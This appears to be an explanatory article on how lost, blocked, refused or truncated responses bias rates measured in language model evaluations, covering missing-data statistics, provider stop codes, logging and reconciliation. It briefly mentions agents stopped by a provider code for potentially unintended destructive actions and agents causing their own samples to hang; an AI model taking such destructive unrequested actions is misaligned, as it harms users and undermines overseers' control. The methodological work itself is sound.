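# Failed Calls, Refusals and Truncated Responses in Language Model Experiments

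## How missing responses change a measured rate

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. To measure how often a model does something, such as giving a wrong answer or helping with a dangerous task, researchers send it a set of prompts and count the responses that do it. They often send each prompt several times, because the same prompt can produce different replies. If 45 of 900 responses are harmful, the rate is 5%. Studies of this kind usually lose some responses, and how researchers handle the missing ones can change the rate a good deal, as well as which of two models looks safer.

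Most studies access the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another over the internet. Each request contains the prompt, the model's name and some settings, and the service returns the response. The researchers' code, called the harness, sends the prompts, runs any tools the model may use, applies limits and stores the results. A grader, which may be a simple program or a second language model, then scores each response. Models read and write text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. A request normally sets a maximum number of output tokens, and the prompt and response together must also fit within the model's context length, the most text it can handle at once.

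A planned sample is one prompt at one repetition that the study set out to run, whether or not it produced an answer, so 200 prompts at five repetitions make 1,000 planned samples. An attempt is one try at getting a response for a planned sample, and a sample may have several. The label for how an attempt or a sample ended is its outcome category. The bad endings are mostly these:

- The call fails, because the network drops the connection or because the client has exceeded its rate limit, the number of requests the service will accept from it in a given time.
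- A safety classifier or content filter, separate from the model, stops the request or the response. This is a filter block. Some services then offer a fallback, in which a second model answers the request that the requested model's classifiers declined.
- The model itself declines, in its own words or by a refusal signal. This is a model refusal.
- A limit on output tokens or context length, or a stop string (a piece of text that ends the response wherever it appears), cuts the response off. This is truncation.
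- A time limit runs out before the call or task has finished, which is a timeout.
- The response arrives whole, but the grader gives no verdict on it.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sorted the results of 11,528 calls to eight models into valid answers, deflections, hedges, refusals, malformed output and errors. It counted truncation separately because a response can hit the token limit and still contain a readable answer.

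When responses are missing, the researcher has to choose which samples to include in the denominator. The answered-only rate divides by only the samples with a usable response, an approach statisticians call complete-case analysis. Coverage is the share of planned samples that received a usable response and a score. Published studies differ on the denominator. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, excludes refusals and unreadable outputs. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks them wrong so that a model cannot raise its accuracy by abstaining on hard items.

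### The bias identity

Suppose that a share m of the planned samples ends up missing. Write p_a for the rate of the behaviour among the answered samples, p_m for the rate that the missing samples would have shown, and p for the full rate, which is what the study set out to measure. The full rate is the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

p = (1 − m) × p_a + m × p_m

Subtracting this from p_a gives

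p_a − p = m × (p_a − p_m)

The error in a rate computed only from the responses received is the share of responses that are missing multiplied by the difference between the rate among received responses and the rate among missing ones. Survey statisticians have long used the same identity for nonresponse, and Groves and Couper derive it for the mean of any survey question in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*.

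Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts receive an answer and 45 of those answers show the behaviour, so the answered-only rate is 5%. If 60 of the 100 missing responses would have shown it too, the full count is 105 and the full rate is 10.5%. The identity gives the same gap, 0.1 × (5% − 60%) = −5.5 percentage points. If only five of the 100 would have shown it, the full rate would also be 5%. The 900 answers can't determine how many of the missing responses would have shown the behaviour. That number could be anything from 0 to 100, so the bounds on the full rate are 4.5% and 14.5%.

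The error is the share of responses that are missing multiplied by the difference between the observed and missing means, so a larger loss can produce a smaller error. Groves and Couper illustrate this with a survey of quarterly spending on clothes in which respondents report $201 on average. If 5% of people do not respond and would have reported $501 on average, the survey's mean is $15.00 too low. If 40% do not respond but would have reported $228, it is only $10.80 too low. If 40% do not respond and would have reported $501, it is $120 too low. For real surveys, the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measures of bias. Readers of a study that reports 98% coverage therefore also need to know how much the missing responses differ from the observed ones.

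The effect of missing responses depends on the size of the rate being measured. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how models reason about preferences, one model's run lost 185 of 8,640 responses, or 2.1%. Accuracy was 85.29% among the answered responses, and it would be 83.46% if every missing response were wrong and 85.60% if every one were right. Few readers would change their view of a model over that difference. But the same 2% loss can hide most cases of a rare behaviour. If one answered response in 1,000 is harmful and a quarter of the missing ones would have been, the full rate is about 0.6%, six times the reported figure. Small losses are therefore a bigger problem for much safety research, which measures rare behaviours, than for accuracy benchmarks.

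Sometimes enough of a truncated response survives to tell whether it was a refusal. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how models treat requests that would shift power, capped responses at 5,000 output tokens and compared the truncated responses with the rest. In English, 59% of the truncated responses to power-shifting requests were refusals, against 14% of the others, though the first figure rests on only 17 responses. In Swahili, the rates were 56% and 17%. The cap truncated 0.44% of all responses in English and 5.37% in Swahili. If it affected power-shifting requests as often as the others, leaving out the truncated responses would lower the refusal rate on power-shifting requests by about 0.2 points in English and about two points in Swahili. Two models accounted for most of the Swahili truncations, and *PowerBench* excludes both from its language analyses.

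Running more prompts does not reduce the bias from missing responses. For 45 cases in 900 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%, far below the true rate of 10.5%. With 100 times as many prompts and the same pattern of loss, the interval narrows to within about 0.14 points of 5%, which is still the wrong rate. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) makes the same point about election polls, noting that with an unlimited sample, only nonresponse bias remains. In a New York Times/Siena College poll with a 1.4% response rate, if non-respondents differ from respondents by at most 10 points in a known direction, the bias can still reach 4.9 points after the pollster moves the estimate to the middle of the possible range.

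### Comparing two models

Many studies care less about the rate itself than about whether one model has a higher rate than another, and it is tempting to hope that the errors cancel. Suppose models A and B both have a full rate of 10.5%. All 1,000 of A's responses arrive, and the study counts 105 cases. B runs behind a filter that removes 100 responses, 60 of which showed the behaviour, and the study counts 45 cases in 900. A comes out at 10.5% and B at 5%, although the two models behave identically and the whole difference comes from the filter. (Someone who wants to know what B's users actually receive may care about the filter too, but then the right figure is 45 in 1,000, or 4.5%, and still not 5%.)

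The error in a difference between two rates is the difference between their two errors:

m_A × (p_aA − p_mA) − m_B × (p_aB − p_mB)

The bias in the measured difference between two models is zero if both lose the same share of responses and the lost responses differ from the answered ones by the same amount in each. Groves and Couper give an example in which only the second condition holds. Among women on welfare who responded, 50% of one group and 30% of another have jobs. If 5% of the first group and 50% of the second are missing, and the employment rate of the missing women is 50 points higher in both groups (one end of the range that they consider), the full rates are 52.5% and 55%. The first group's 20-point lead becomes a 2.5-point deficit.

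Losses in language model studies are often spread unevenly across models. In one run of *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, 860 of 36,227 responses failed, or 2.4%. But 757 of those failures came from one model, Ministral Reasoning, which lost 36% of its 2,131 responses, while 13 of the 17 models lost none. The overall rate therefore doesn't describe any of the models. Loss rates can also differ between conditions in the same experiment. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes/no judgments, could not read a yes or no from 9.71% of responses in its baseline condition, compared with 6.29% in the condition saturated with "no".

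### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

The study never observes one quantity in the identity, p_m. What a researcher may assume about it depends on why the responses went missing. Statisticians sort the reasons into three kinds: missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) and missing not at random (MNAR). The scheme goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gaps. The names are misleading, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's original paper did not use the term "missing completely at random" and that later authors have given "missing at random" more than one meaning.

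Responses are missing completely at random when every planned sample has the same chance of being lost. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. In a language model study, the equivalent is a network fault that drops one call in ten regardless of the prompt or the reply. The missing responses are then a random subset, p_m equals p_a apart from chance, and the study loses only some precision.

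Missing at random is a weaker condition. The chance of losing a response may depend on variables the study has recorded, but among samples with the same values of those variables, it doesn't depend on what the response would have been. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 prompts are about chemistry, where 30% of responses are harmful, and 800 are about other subjects, where 5% are. The full rate is 10%. If a filter that looks only at the prompt's topic blocks half of the chemistry prompts, 100 chemistry responses remain, 30 of them harmful, along with the 800 others, 40 of them harmful. The answered-only rate falls to 7.8%. The rate within each topic is still right, so weighting the topics by their planned shares recovers the 10%. This works only if some chemistry prompts get through, because otherwise there are no chemistry responses to weight.

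In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), content filters blocked 26 of 1,400 responses, all to Norwegian prompts. Each model lost as many responses when asked to answer in Norwegian as when asked to answer in English. The losses seem to have depended on the prompt, whose language the study recorded.

A response is missing not at random when its chance of being lost depends on what it would have said, even after allowing for everything recorded about the prompt. For example, a filter may read the model's answer and block it because it is harmful. *What is the difference between missing completely at random* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) describes a similar case in medicine. Doctors are more likely to weigh patients and record the result if they can see that the patients are overweight, so the records overrepresent heavier people, even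 among patients whose records are otherwise the same. In *AMEL*, many of the unreadable responses came from two models that gave answers like "This depends on" instead of yes or no, so these responses were also missing because of their content.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three kinds of missing data, but it classifies safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as missing "completely at random". That is hard to defend for refusals, because *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* concludes that refusal depends on the pairing of a model with a question format. In that study, the format that asked models directly for an exchange rate between outcomes drew 8.6% refusals.

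### Why the surviving answers cannot settle it

Researchers can test whether lost responses are related to recorded features. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, checked whether its failures were related to the model, the domain, the difficulty of the question and the length of the response, and concluded that they were not completely random. Such tests can rule out that responses are missing "completely at random", but they cannot show whether a loss also depended on the unseen answer.

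The 1,000 prompts show why. Here are two accounts of the same study, one with a random fault and one with a filter that mostly catches harmful answers:

| | Random fault | Filter triggered by the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses the model produced | 50 | 105 |
| Chance of losing a harmful response | 10% | 57% |
| Chance of losing a harmless response | 10% | 4.5% |
| Harmful responses that survive | 45 | 45 |
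| Harmless responses that survive | 855 | 855 |
| Missing responses | 100 | 100 |

The researcher sees only the last three rows, which are identical under the two accounts, while the full rates are 5% and 10.5%. No statistical test can tell the accounts apart, because any test can use only those three numbers. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove the general result in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. A researcher can take any fitted model that assumes values are missing not at random, keep everything it implies about the observed data, and replace only its predictions for the missing values with those that "missing at random" would give. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well and can imply a quite different full rate.

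Bhaskaran and Smeeth call "missing at random" a "fundamentally untestable assumption" for this reason, and advise researchers to argue for it from background knowledge. Recording more about each prompt makes the argument easier, because it leaves fewer ways for the lost and surviving responses to differ. Evidence from outside the surviving answers can be more useful. Survey researchers look for it in what *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* calls an external "gold standard" data source, or in detailed information about everyone they tried to reach. Researchers querying a language model may have a more direct source, since the provider often attaches a code to each failed call. If the code shows that a classifier stopped the response partway through, a random fault is no longer a believable explanation, but the code doesn't show how many of the blocked answers were harmful.

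## Recording how every call ended

A provider's code is useful only if the harness saves it. If a harness stores only the text of each response, a blocked prompt, a dropped connection and a model that used up its tokens before writing anything all produce the same empty cell. To tell them apart later, a researcher needs a fixed list of outcome categories and a record of every attempt, including failed ones.

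### Outcome categories

The table below sorts the categories by what ended the attempt. This matters for the analysis because a network fault is rarely related to what the answer would have been, while a filter often is.

| Who ended the attempt | Outcome category | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | Complete response | The model finished and returned text |
| | Model refusal | The model finished, but declined the request |
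| | Empty response | The model ended its turn normally and returned no text |
| | Malformed tool call | The model called a tool in a form that the harness could not run |
| Provider's filter | Filter block on the prompt | A classifier stopped the request before any output |
| | Filter block on the response | A classifier stopped or withheld the model's output |
| Network or service | Failed call | Rate limit, server fault or dropped connection |
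| Harness | Truncation | A token limit, the context length or a stop string cut the response off |
| | Timeout | The harness's time limit ran out |
| | Harness error | A bug, an invalid request or a crash |
| Grader | No verdict | The response arrived, but the grader could not score it |

Truncation is classed under the harness because the researcher chooses the token limit and stop strings, and the harness determines how much of the context length the prompt takes up. This is a judgement call, and classing it under the model would also be reasonable, since a long-winded model reaches the same limit more often than a terse one. Applying the same rule to every model in the study matters more than which rule is chosen.

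A response can also fit two categories. For example, many of the truncated responses in *PowerBench* were refusals. The simplest solution is to use the category for how the attempt ended and a separate field for what the text contains. A refusal that hits the token limit is then categorized as "truncation" and also marked as a refusal.

### The providers' codes

Each provider reports endings differently. The codes for Claude below come from Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, and those for Gemini come from Google's *GenerateContentResponse*. OpenAI's *Get a model response* and *Chat* document its two interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI models through Azure, which adds its own filter, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes that filter's signals. The numbers are HTTP status codes. 200 means the request succeeded, codes in the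 400s usually mean the service rejected it, and codes in the 500s mean a fault on the service's side.

| Outcome | Claude | OpenAI and Azure | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | `end_turn` | `stop`, or status `completed` | `STOP` |
| Model refusal | `end_turn`, with the refusal in the text | A separate `refusal` field or item, or ordinary text | `STOP`, with the refusal in the text |
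| Malformed tool call | No separate code | No separate code | `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`, `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL` |
| Filter block on the prompt | `refusal` | OpenAI: error codes such as `bio_policy` and perhaps `invalid_prompt`. Azure: HTTP 400 with code `content_filter` | `blockReason`, and no answer |
| Filter block on the response | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, `BLOCKLIST`, `SPII`, `RECITATION`, `MODEL_ARMOR` |
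| Failed call | HTTP 429 or 5xx | `rate_limit_exceeded`, `server_error` | HTTP 429 or 5xx |
| Truncation | `max_tokens`, `model_context_window_exceeded`, `stop_sequence` | `length` or `max_output_tokens`; `stop` for a stop string | `MAX_TOKENS`; `STOP` for a stop string |
| Harness error | Other HTTP 4xx | Other HTTP 4xx, `invalid_image` and similar codes | HTTP 400 or 403 |
| Not an ending | `tool_use`, `pause_turn` | `tool_calls`, `queued`, `in_progress` | No separate code |

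The codes in the last row mean that the harness still has something to do. `tool_use` means it should run a tool and return the result. `pause_turn` means the tool loop on Anthropic's servers has reached its limit (ten iterations by default), and the harness should send the response back so the model can continue. If the harness instead passes the text to the grader, it has caused the failure.

Claude's API returns one code when a response ends naturally and another when a stop string cuts it off, and it also returns the string. OpenAI and Gemini use a single code for both. A researcher who sets stop strings for all three can therefore count these truncations only for Claude. Avoiding stop strings is safest unless the task needs them.

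OpenAI's Responses interface has 21 error codes. Fourteen concern images, so a text-only study will mostly meet the other seven, which include `server_error`, `rate_limit_exceeded`, `invalid_prompt`, `bio_policy` and `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI doesn't define most of these, so a researcher who gets `invalid_prompt` has to read the error message to learn whether the request was malformed or broke a policy. The misalignment code can come with an error type, such as "potentially_unintended_destructive_activity", so it seems to stop agents (models that act through tools) when an action looks harmful and unintended. A study that counts such actions would lose the cases it is looking for, and recording every error as a service fault would hide the loss.

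These lists also change, and they differ between interfaces of the same provider. OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, the reference for a beta version of the Responses interface, lists 19 error codes and two reasons for an incomplete response (`max_output_tokens` and `content_filter`), while the main reference lists 21 error codes and four reasons. Google lists separate error codes for Gemini's Interactions API. The harness should therefore put any code it doesn't recognise into a separate category and warn the researcher. Providers' example code often doesn't do this, because it is written to keep an application running. One of Anthropic's examples handles every stop reason it doesn't name by returning the first piece of text, or an empty string if there is none.

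### The same block in different places

Recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, run with safety classifiers. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns HTTP 200 with the stop reason `refusal`, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, so code that checks only for errors will count the call as a success. If the block comes before any output, the list that normally holds the text is empty. Code that reads the first item of the list will then crash, and the harness may log the block as its own bug.

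On Azure, a blocked prompt returns HTTP 400, the same status that many services use for a badly formed request. For a blocked prompt, the error's `code` field reads `content_filter`. Harmless prompts can be blocked too. dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, reported a block on a routine product search in a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. If Azure's filter stops the response instead of the prompt, the call returns HTTP 200 with the finish reason `content_filter` and usually no text.

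Gemini returns a list of candidates, which are alternative answers to one prompt. When a filter blocks the prompt, there are no candidates, and a field called `promptFeedback` gives the reason. When a filter blocks the response, Google says there is a candidate with no content and no `promptFeedback`. According to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a blocked request has an HTTP status of 200.

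These differences can make two models that behave identically appear to have different refusal rates. Suppose a study sends 1,000 prompts to Claude and 1,000 to an OpenAI model on Azure. Filters block 60 prompts on each service, and neither model refuses anything itself. If the harness counts the stop reason `refusal` as a refusal and drops every HTTP error, Claude's refusal rate is 6% and the other model's is 0 in 940.

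One code can also cover both a classifier's decision and the model's own. Anthropic describes `refusal` as Claude declining to respond but also attributes the code to safety classifiers, so this report counts it as a filter block. OpenAI uses `content_filter` for content that its filters removed and a separate `refusal` field for a message that the model generated. Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), combines the two. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, what Inspect calls a model refusal has the stop reason `content_filter`. By default, Inspect treats the sample as normal and scores whatever the model had produced, but with the option `fail_on_refusal` it records an error and the sample fails. Two teams running the same test can therefore get different numbers of errors from identical responses. Anyone analysing Inspect logs has to look for the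 provider's original code to learn whether a classifier or the model declined.

Some blocks have little to do with harm. Claude's `refusal` comes with a category. One category, `reasoning_extraction`, covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its response. Anthropic's examples include a scratchpad section before the answer and a reasoning field in structured output, both of which researchers often ask for. If one condition of an experiment asks for a scratchpad and the other doesn't, the classifier may block responses only in the scratchpad condition. Another category, `frontier_llm`, covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, and Anthropic warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. The category can also stay null when a block fits no named area, so the harness should accept null as a valid value.

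The category also gives some indication of how likely a block is to be a false positive. Anthropic charges for blocks before any output in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories, because it measures few false positives there as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for those in `cyber` or `general_harms`. This suggests that a larger share of blocks in those two categories are false positives, though Anthropic doesn't publish the rates.

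Some of Gemini's codes are just as ambiguous. `RECITATION` means that an answer was removed because it may repeat text from a source. The block reason `OTHER` can mean harmful content, but Google also lists the prompt's language as a possible cause, and its *Troubleshooting guide* warns that prompts in unsupported languages can produce blocked responses. Researchers running a multilingual study should record each prompt's language beside the code and count blocks by language before interpreting them.

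Azure also lets a request complete unfiltered if its content filter is down or too slow. The only sign is an error message in the `content_filter_results` field. A run can therefore mix filtered and unfiltered responses, including harmful answers the filter would have blocked.

### Refusals written as ordinary text

When Claude declines a request and no classifier intervenes, the response is ordinary text with the stop reason `end_turn`. OpenAI provides a separate field for the model's own refusals, but its models can still decline in ordinary text. The harness therefore has to detect these refusals from the response text, usually with a list of phrases or a second model as classifier.

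Both methods flag some replies that aren't refusals and miss some that are. A search for "I can't" flags a reply such as "I can't find any error in this proof", and it misses a reply that answers a safer question than the one in the prompt. (The next section covers whether that second reply should count as a refusal.) Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are refusals, and that the detector finds 90% of them but also flags 2% of the other responses. It flags 45 refusals and 19 answers, 64 in all. The measured refusal rate is 6.4% instead of 5%, and about 30% of the flagged responses aren't refusals. If the study then drops every flagged response, it loses 19 answers and keeps five refusals as if they were answers.

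A person can estimate these error rates by reading a random sample of flagged responses and another of unflagged ones. Write s for the share of refusals that the detector finds and f for the share of other responses that it flags. Then

true refusal rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

which in the example gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05. The correction fixes the total, but it doesn't show which responses the detector got wrong.

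Missed refusals are harder to find than false alarms. In the example, only five of the 936 unflagged responses are refusals, so someone who reads 100 of them at random will probably find none. Reading the most suspicious unflagged responses, such as the very short ones, is more efficient, but that sample isn't random and can't be used to estimate s directly. Error rates can also differ between models because models phrase their refusals differently, so a detector needs to be checked again on each new model.

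### Responses with no text

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, which the API usually hides or summarises, before the visible answer. OpenAI counts both against the output limit, so a model can reach the limit before it has written any of its answer. *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes trials of this with GPT-5.2-Codex. On one prompt with a limit of 400 tokens, the model returned text in all five trials at low reasoning effort, but returned none in two of five at medium effort and in all five at high effort. With a much shorter prompt at high effort, it returned no text in all five trials even with a limit of 800. Five trials per setting is very few, but the basic effect isn't in doubt, because the post also quotes a warning about it from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models.

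The codes show that this is truncation. The response has the status `incomplete`, the reason `max_output_tokens`, and a positive count of output tokens. But a harness that reads only `output_text`, a convenience property that joins all the visible text, gets just an empty string.

A call that ends normally can also return an empty string. Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and the code `end_turn`, which Anthropic says typically happens after a tool result. In *finishReason STOP but parts is missing inside candidate*, a user of Gemini 2.5 Pro reported HTTP 200 and `STOP` with no content on 70–80% of requests for almost two weeks. This is one user's account of one application, but it shows how many calls in a run can fail with a normal code.

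Empty strings are a particular problem because the grader will usually score them. A grader checking an empty response for harmful instructions would reasonably mark it harmless. If all 100 missing responses in the earlier example were empty strings, scoring them as harmless would put the rate at its lower bound. The harness should check for text before it calls the grader and record responses without any text in a separate category.

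The service can also cut the input without changing the stop code. OpenAI's Responses interface has a setting called `truncation`. If it is `disabled`, the default, a prompt that exceeds the context length fails with HTTP 400. If it is `auto`, the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. The model then answers normally, perhaps without the instructions that the experiment was testing. Researchers should keep the default and record the setting with each request.

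### One record per attempt

The harness should write one record for each attempt, and write it to disk before the grader or anything else processes the response. The record needs these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | Prompt ID, repetition number, experimental condition and attempt number |
| Raw request | Everything sent, including limits, stop strings, and the fallback and truncation settings |
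| Raw response | Everything received, including partial text |
| Codes | HTTP status, stop or finish reason, error code and filter category |
| Models | The model requested and the model that answered |
| Tokens | Input, reasoning and visible output |
| Times | When the attempt started, when the first output arrived and when it ended |
| Error text | The full message |
| Provider's ID | The identifier that the provider gave the response |
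| Outcome | The category, whether the text is a refusal, and the version of the rules that decided both |

Saving the raw response lets a researcher correct a mistake in the categories later without calling the model again, since a second call may produce a different answer. Saving the raw request, exactly as sent, is the only way to know whether a retry changed the prompt. For example, when Claude returns an empty response, Anthropic suggests, as a last resort, adding a new user message that asks the model to continue. The model is then responding to a slightly different conversation.

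Error text is worth keeping because a person can use it to classify unclear cases, but it is a poor basis for automatic rules. Anthropic warns that the wording of its explanations can change and advises developers to display them without parsing them. Automatic rules should assign categories from the codes wherever possible.

The log should record both the requested model and the one that answered, because they can differ. With Claude's fallback option, the top-level `model` field names the model that produced the response, and `usage.iterations` lists every attempt within the call, including the one the classifiers stopped. After a conversation has fallen back once, later turns can go straight to the second model without the usual marker in the content, so these two fields are the only evidence of the switch.

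#### Retries that the harness doesn't see

Most harnesses call a model through the provider's client library, which may retry failed calls automatically. By default, Google's Python library retries timeouts, network faults, rate limits and server errors up to four times, waiting about one second before the first retry and at most 60 seconds before any later one. The harness receives only the final result, so its log may show one successful call where several attempts failed first. Anthropic's library has an optional component that resends requests blocked by a classifier to the next model on a list. If a researcher turns it on and logs only the final text, the blocks will be missing from the data.

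The clean solution is to switch off the library's retries, if possible, and have the harness retry instead, so that every attempt is recorded. Otherwise, timestamps can hint that the library retried. Gemini's responses include the time the request reached the server. If the library retried, that time should be at least a second or so after the harness made the call, provided the two clocks agree.

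#### Streamed responses

Services can stream a response, sending it in pieces as the model writes it. Claude's stop reason is null at the start of the stream and arrives near the end, in a single type of event. If the connection drops halfway, the harness has no stop reason, and the partial text can look like a short, complete answer. The harness should record any stream that ends without a stop reason as a failed call with partial output. Gemini, by contrast, sends the reason for a blocked prompt only in the first piece. The harness should therefore store every event in the stream.

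Partial output before a filter block is direct evidence about the missing responses. The stop code shows only that a classifier intervened, while the partial text may show whether the model was partway through harmful instructions or writing something harmless. Anthropic advises developers to discard this text, which is sensible for an application, but researchers should keep it in the log, mark it as blocked, and not pass it to the grader as a complete answer.

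Streaming also preserves more of this evidence. On Azure, a streamed response delivers each segment as the model completes it, until the filter stops the stream, while a non-streamed response usually has no content if the filter acts. When a non-streamed Claude request falls back to another model partway through, the response omits the first model's partial text and keeps only its token count. A researcher who wants to know what the filter removed should stream every request in every condition.

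### Crashes and stalled samples

A harness can also lose responses that it has already received. In Inspect, if an error occurs in the code but the program ends normally, the log has the status "error" and holds all the samples completed before the error. If the program stops suddenly, for example because the computer runs out of memory, the log keeps the status "started" and lacks the samples that were still running and any completed samples that Inspect had not yet written to it.

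Inspect keeps samples it has not yet written to the log in a separate database on disk, and the researcher can recover them with the command `inspect log recover`. According to UK AISI, the database lasts three days after the program exits. If a run crashes on a Thursday evening and nobody looks at it until the following Tuesday, the completed but unwritten samples are gone, and the harness has to run them again and may get different answers. Inspect's own commands for retrying an evaluation try to recover the database automatically, so this mainly affects people who leave a crashed run alone or restart it by other means.

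By default, Inspect recovers any sample that was running at the time of the crash as a cancelled error, and a later retry runs it again. UK AISI warns that in tests of agents this can repeat forever, because a few samples hang, someone kills the program, and the retry runs the same samples, which hang again. The option `--incomplete-action error` breaks the loop by recording the unfinished samples as stopped by the operator. Another option, `--incomplete-max`, limits how many samples this may affect, so that a log doesn't look complete when a provider's outage left most of the run unfinished.

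That choice affects the measured rate, because an agent can cause its own sample to hang, for example by starting a command that never finishes. Such samples are probably not missing at random. They should stay in the log as harness errors, with a note that the operator stopped them. The option also makes the error status of every other failed sample in the log final, so the researcher should first check whether any of those should be retried.

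A retry in Inspect creates a new log file and leaves the old one unchanged. The two files share a task ID, and the researcher needs both because the first contains the failed attempts. When Inspect instead retries single samples within a run, it keeps the earlier errors in a field called `error_retries`.

Some tools can leave failures out of the log. LangSmith, LangChain's evaluation platform, does not log failed runs when `error_handling='ignore'` is set. LangChain recommends this setting as part of a retry procedure. The researcher then finds the examples without a successful run, runs them again and logs the results to the same experiment. This saves money, and every example may end up with an answer, but the finished experiment does not record how many examples failed the first time, or why. Researchers who use this setting should also write the attempt log from their own code.

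### The reconciliation check

Every planned sample must end in exactly one category, and the categories must add up to the number of planned samples. A researcher who plans 200 prompts at five repetitions should be able to produce a table like this one:

| Final outcome | Samples |
|---|---|
| Complete response, scored | 900 |
| Model refusal | 38 |
| Filter block | 27 |
| Truncation | 14 |
| Failed call | 8 |
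| Timeout | 4 |
| Empty response | 3 |
| Grader gave no verdict | 3 |
| No record | 2 |
| Harness error | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 |

A sample that never started, or whose record was erased by a crash, won't appear in the log, so the check has to start from the list of planned samples. The researcher should write out this list before the run, and afterwards match each sample to the log by prompt ID and repetition number. Inspect checks whether a recovered log is complete in a similar way, matching the expected samples by ID and "epoch" (repetition).

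Matching sample IDs finds errors that comparing totals can miss. If a retry leaves two final results for one sample and a crash erases another sample's result, the log of a 1,000-sample run still has 1,000 rows, but matching the IDs finds both the duplicate and the missing sample.

The table can also be incomplete after a successful run. Inspect normally stops an evaluation at the first sample that fails with an error, but a researcher can allow a set share of samples to fail. If that share is 10%, a run of 1,000 samples can lose 100 to errors and still succeed, which is as large a loss as in the previous section's example.

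The researcher should make a separate table for each model and each condition, since one model can account for most of the losses. They should also count attempts separately from samples. If the 1,000 samples took 1,130 attempts, the outcome counts for the attempts should add up to 1,130, and the extra 130 are retries.

Below is a shortened record of the second attempt at one sample, in which a classifier stopped Claude after 96 tokens. The first attempt hit a rate limit and has its own record, with the outcome "failed call". The sample therefore has two records in the log but counts once in the table, under filter blocks.

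```
{
  "prompt_id": "chem-017",
  "repetition": 3,
  "condition": "baseline",
  "attempt": 2,
  "model_requested": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "model_answered": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "started": "2026-10-05T14:02:11Z",
  "first_output": "2026-10-05T14:02:13Z",
  "ended": "2026-10-05T14:02:16Z",
  "http_status": 200,
  "stop_code": "refusal",
  "filter_category": "bio",
  "error_text": null,
  "input_tokens": 412,
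  "output_tokens": 96,
  "partial_text": true,
  "text_is_refusal": false,
  "outcome": "filter block on the response",
  "rules_version": 2,
  "raw_request": "raw/chem-017-3-2-request.json",
  "raw_response": "raw/chem-017-3-2-response.json"
}
```

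## Deciding whether a refusal counts as a result

Once the log shows which samples ended in a model refusal or a filter block, the researcher has to decide how to count them. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, refuses 300 and answers 420 of the other 700 correctly. Its accuracy is 42% of all the questions and 60% of the questions it answered. Both figures are correct, and which one to report depends on what the study is meant to measure.

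### Three questions about the same model

A company choosing a model for its help desk wants to know how the deployed system behaves. A customer who gets a refusal hasn't got a correct answer, whether the model or a filter was responsible, so the refusal counts as an outcome and the right figure is 42%. Refusals are also outcomes in studies of what models will say on sensitive subjects. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that some widely used models are significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. A model's refusal to criticise a government is evidence on that question, so a study that dropped it would lose relevant data.

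A safety team may want to know what the model can do, for example whether it has enough chemistry knowledge to help someone make a weapon. In that case, a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. It might have answered all 300 refused questions correctly or none of them, so the team knows only that its accuracy without refusals would be between 42% and 72%. The 60% figure is right only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

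A researcher may also want to know how the model behaves when it answers, for example how often its medical answers contain a mistake. This calculation uses only the answered prompts, and accuracy is then 60%. Because that figure covers only 70% of the questions, the researcher should report that share beside it.

Content filters make the rate among answered prompts harder to define. If a filter blocks the response, the model engaged with the prompt, so the sample belongs in the denominator, but its score is missing. If a filter blocks the prompt, the model never received it, and you can't tell from the log whether it would have answered.

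The questions a model answers may differ from the ones it refuses, so the rate among answered prompts may not reflect what the model can do, though it is easy to describe it that way. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in clinical research. The "per-protocol effect" of a drug is the effect if every patient had followed the trial's instructions, but people often take it to be the effect among the patients who did follow them, who may differ from the rest.

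### Choosing in advance, as clinical trials do

Clinical trials have had to settle this problem formally, because patients stop taking the drug, take other drugs as well, or die before the final measurement. The main guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common rules for drug trials. Regulators in the US, Europe and China have adopted it.

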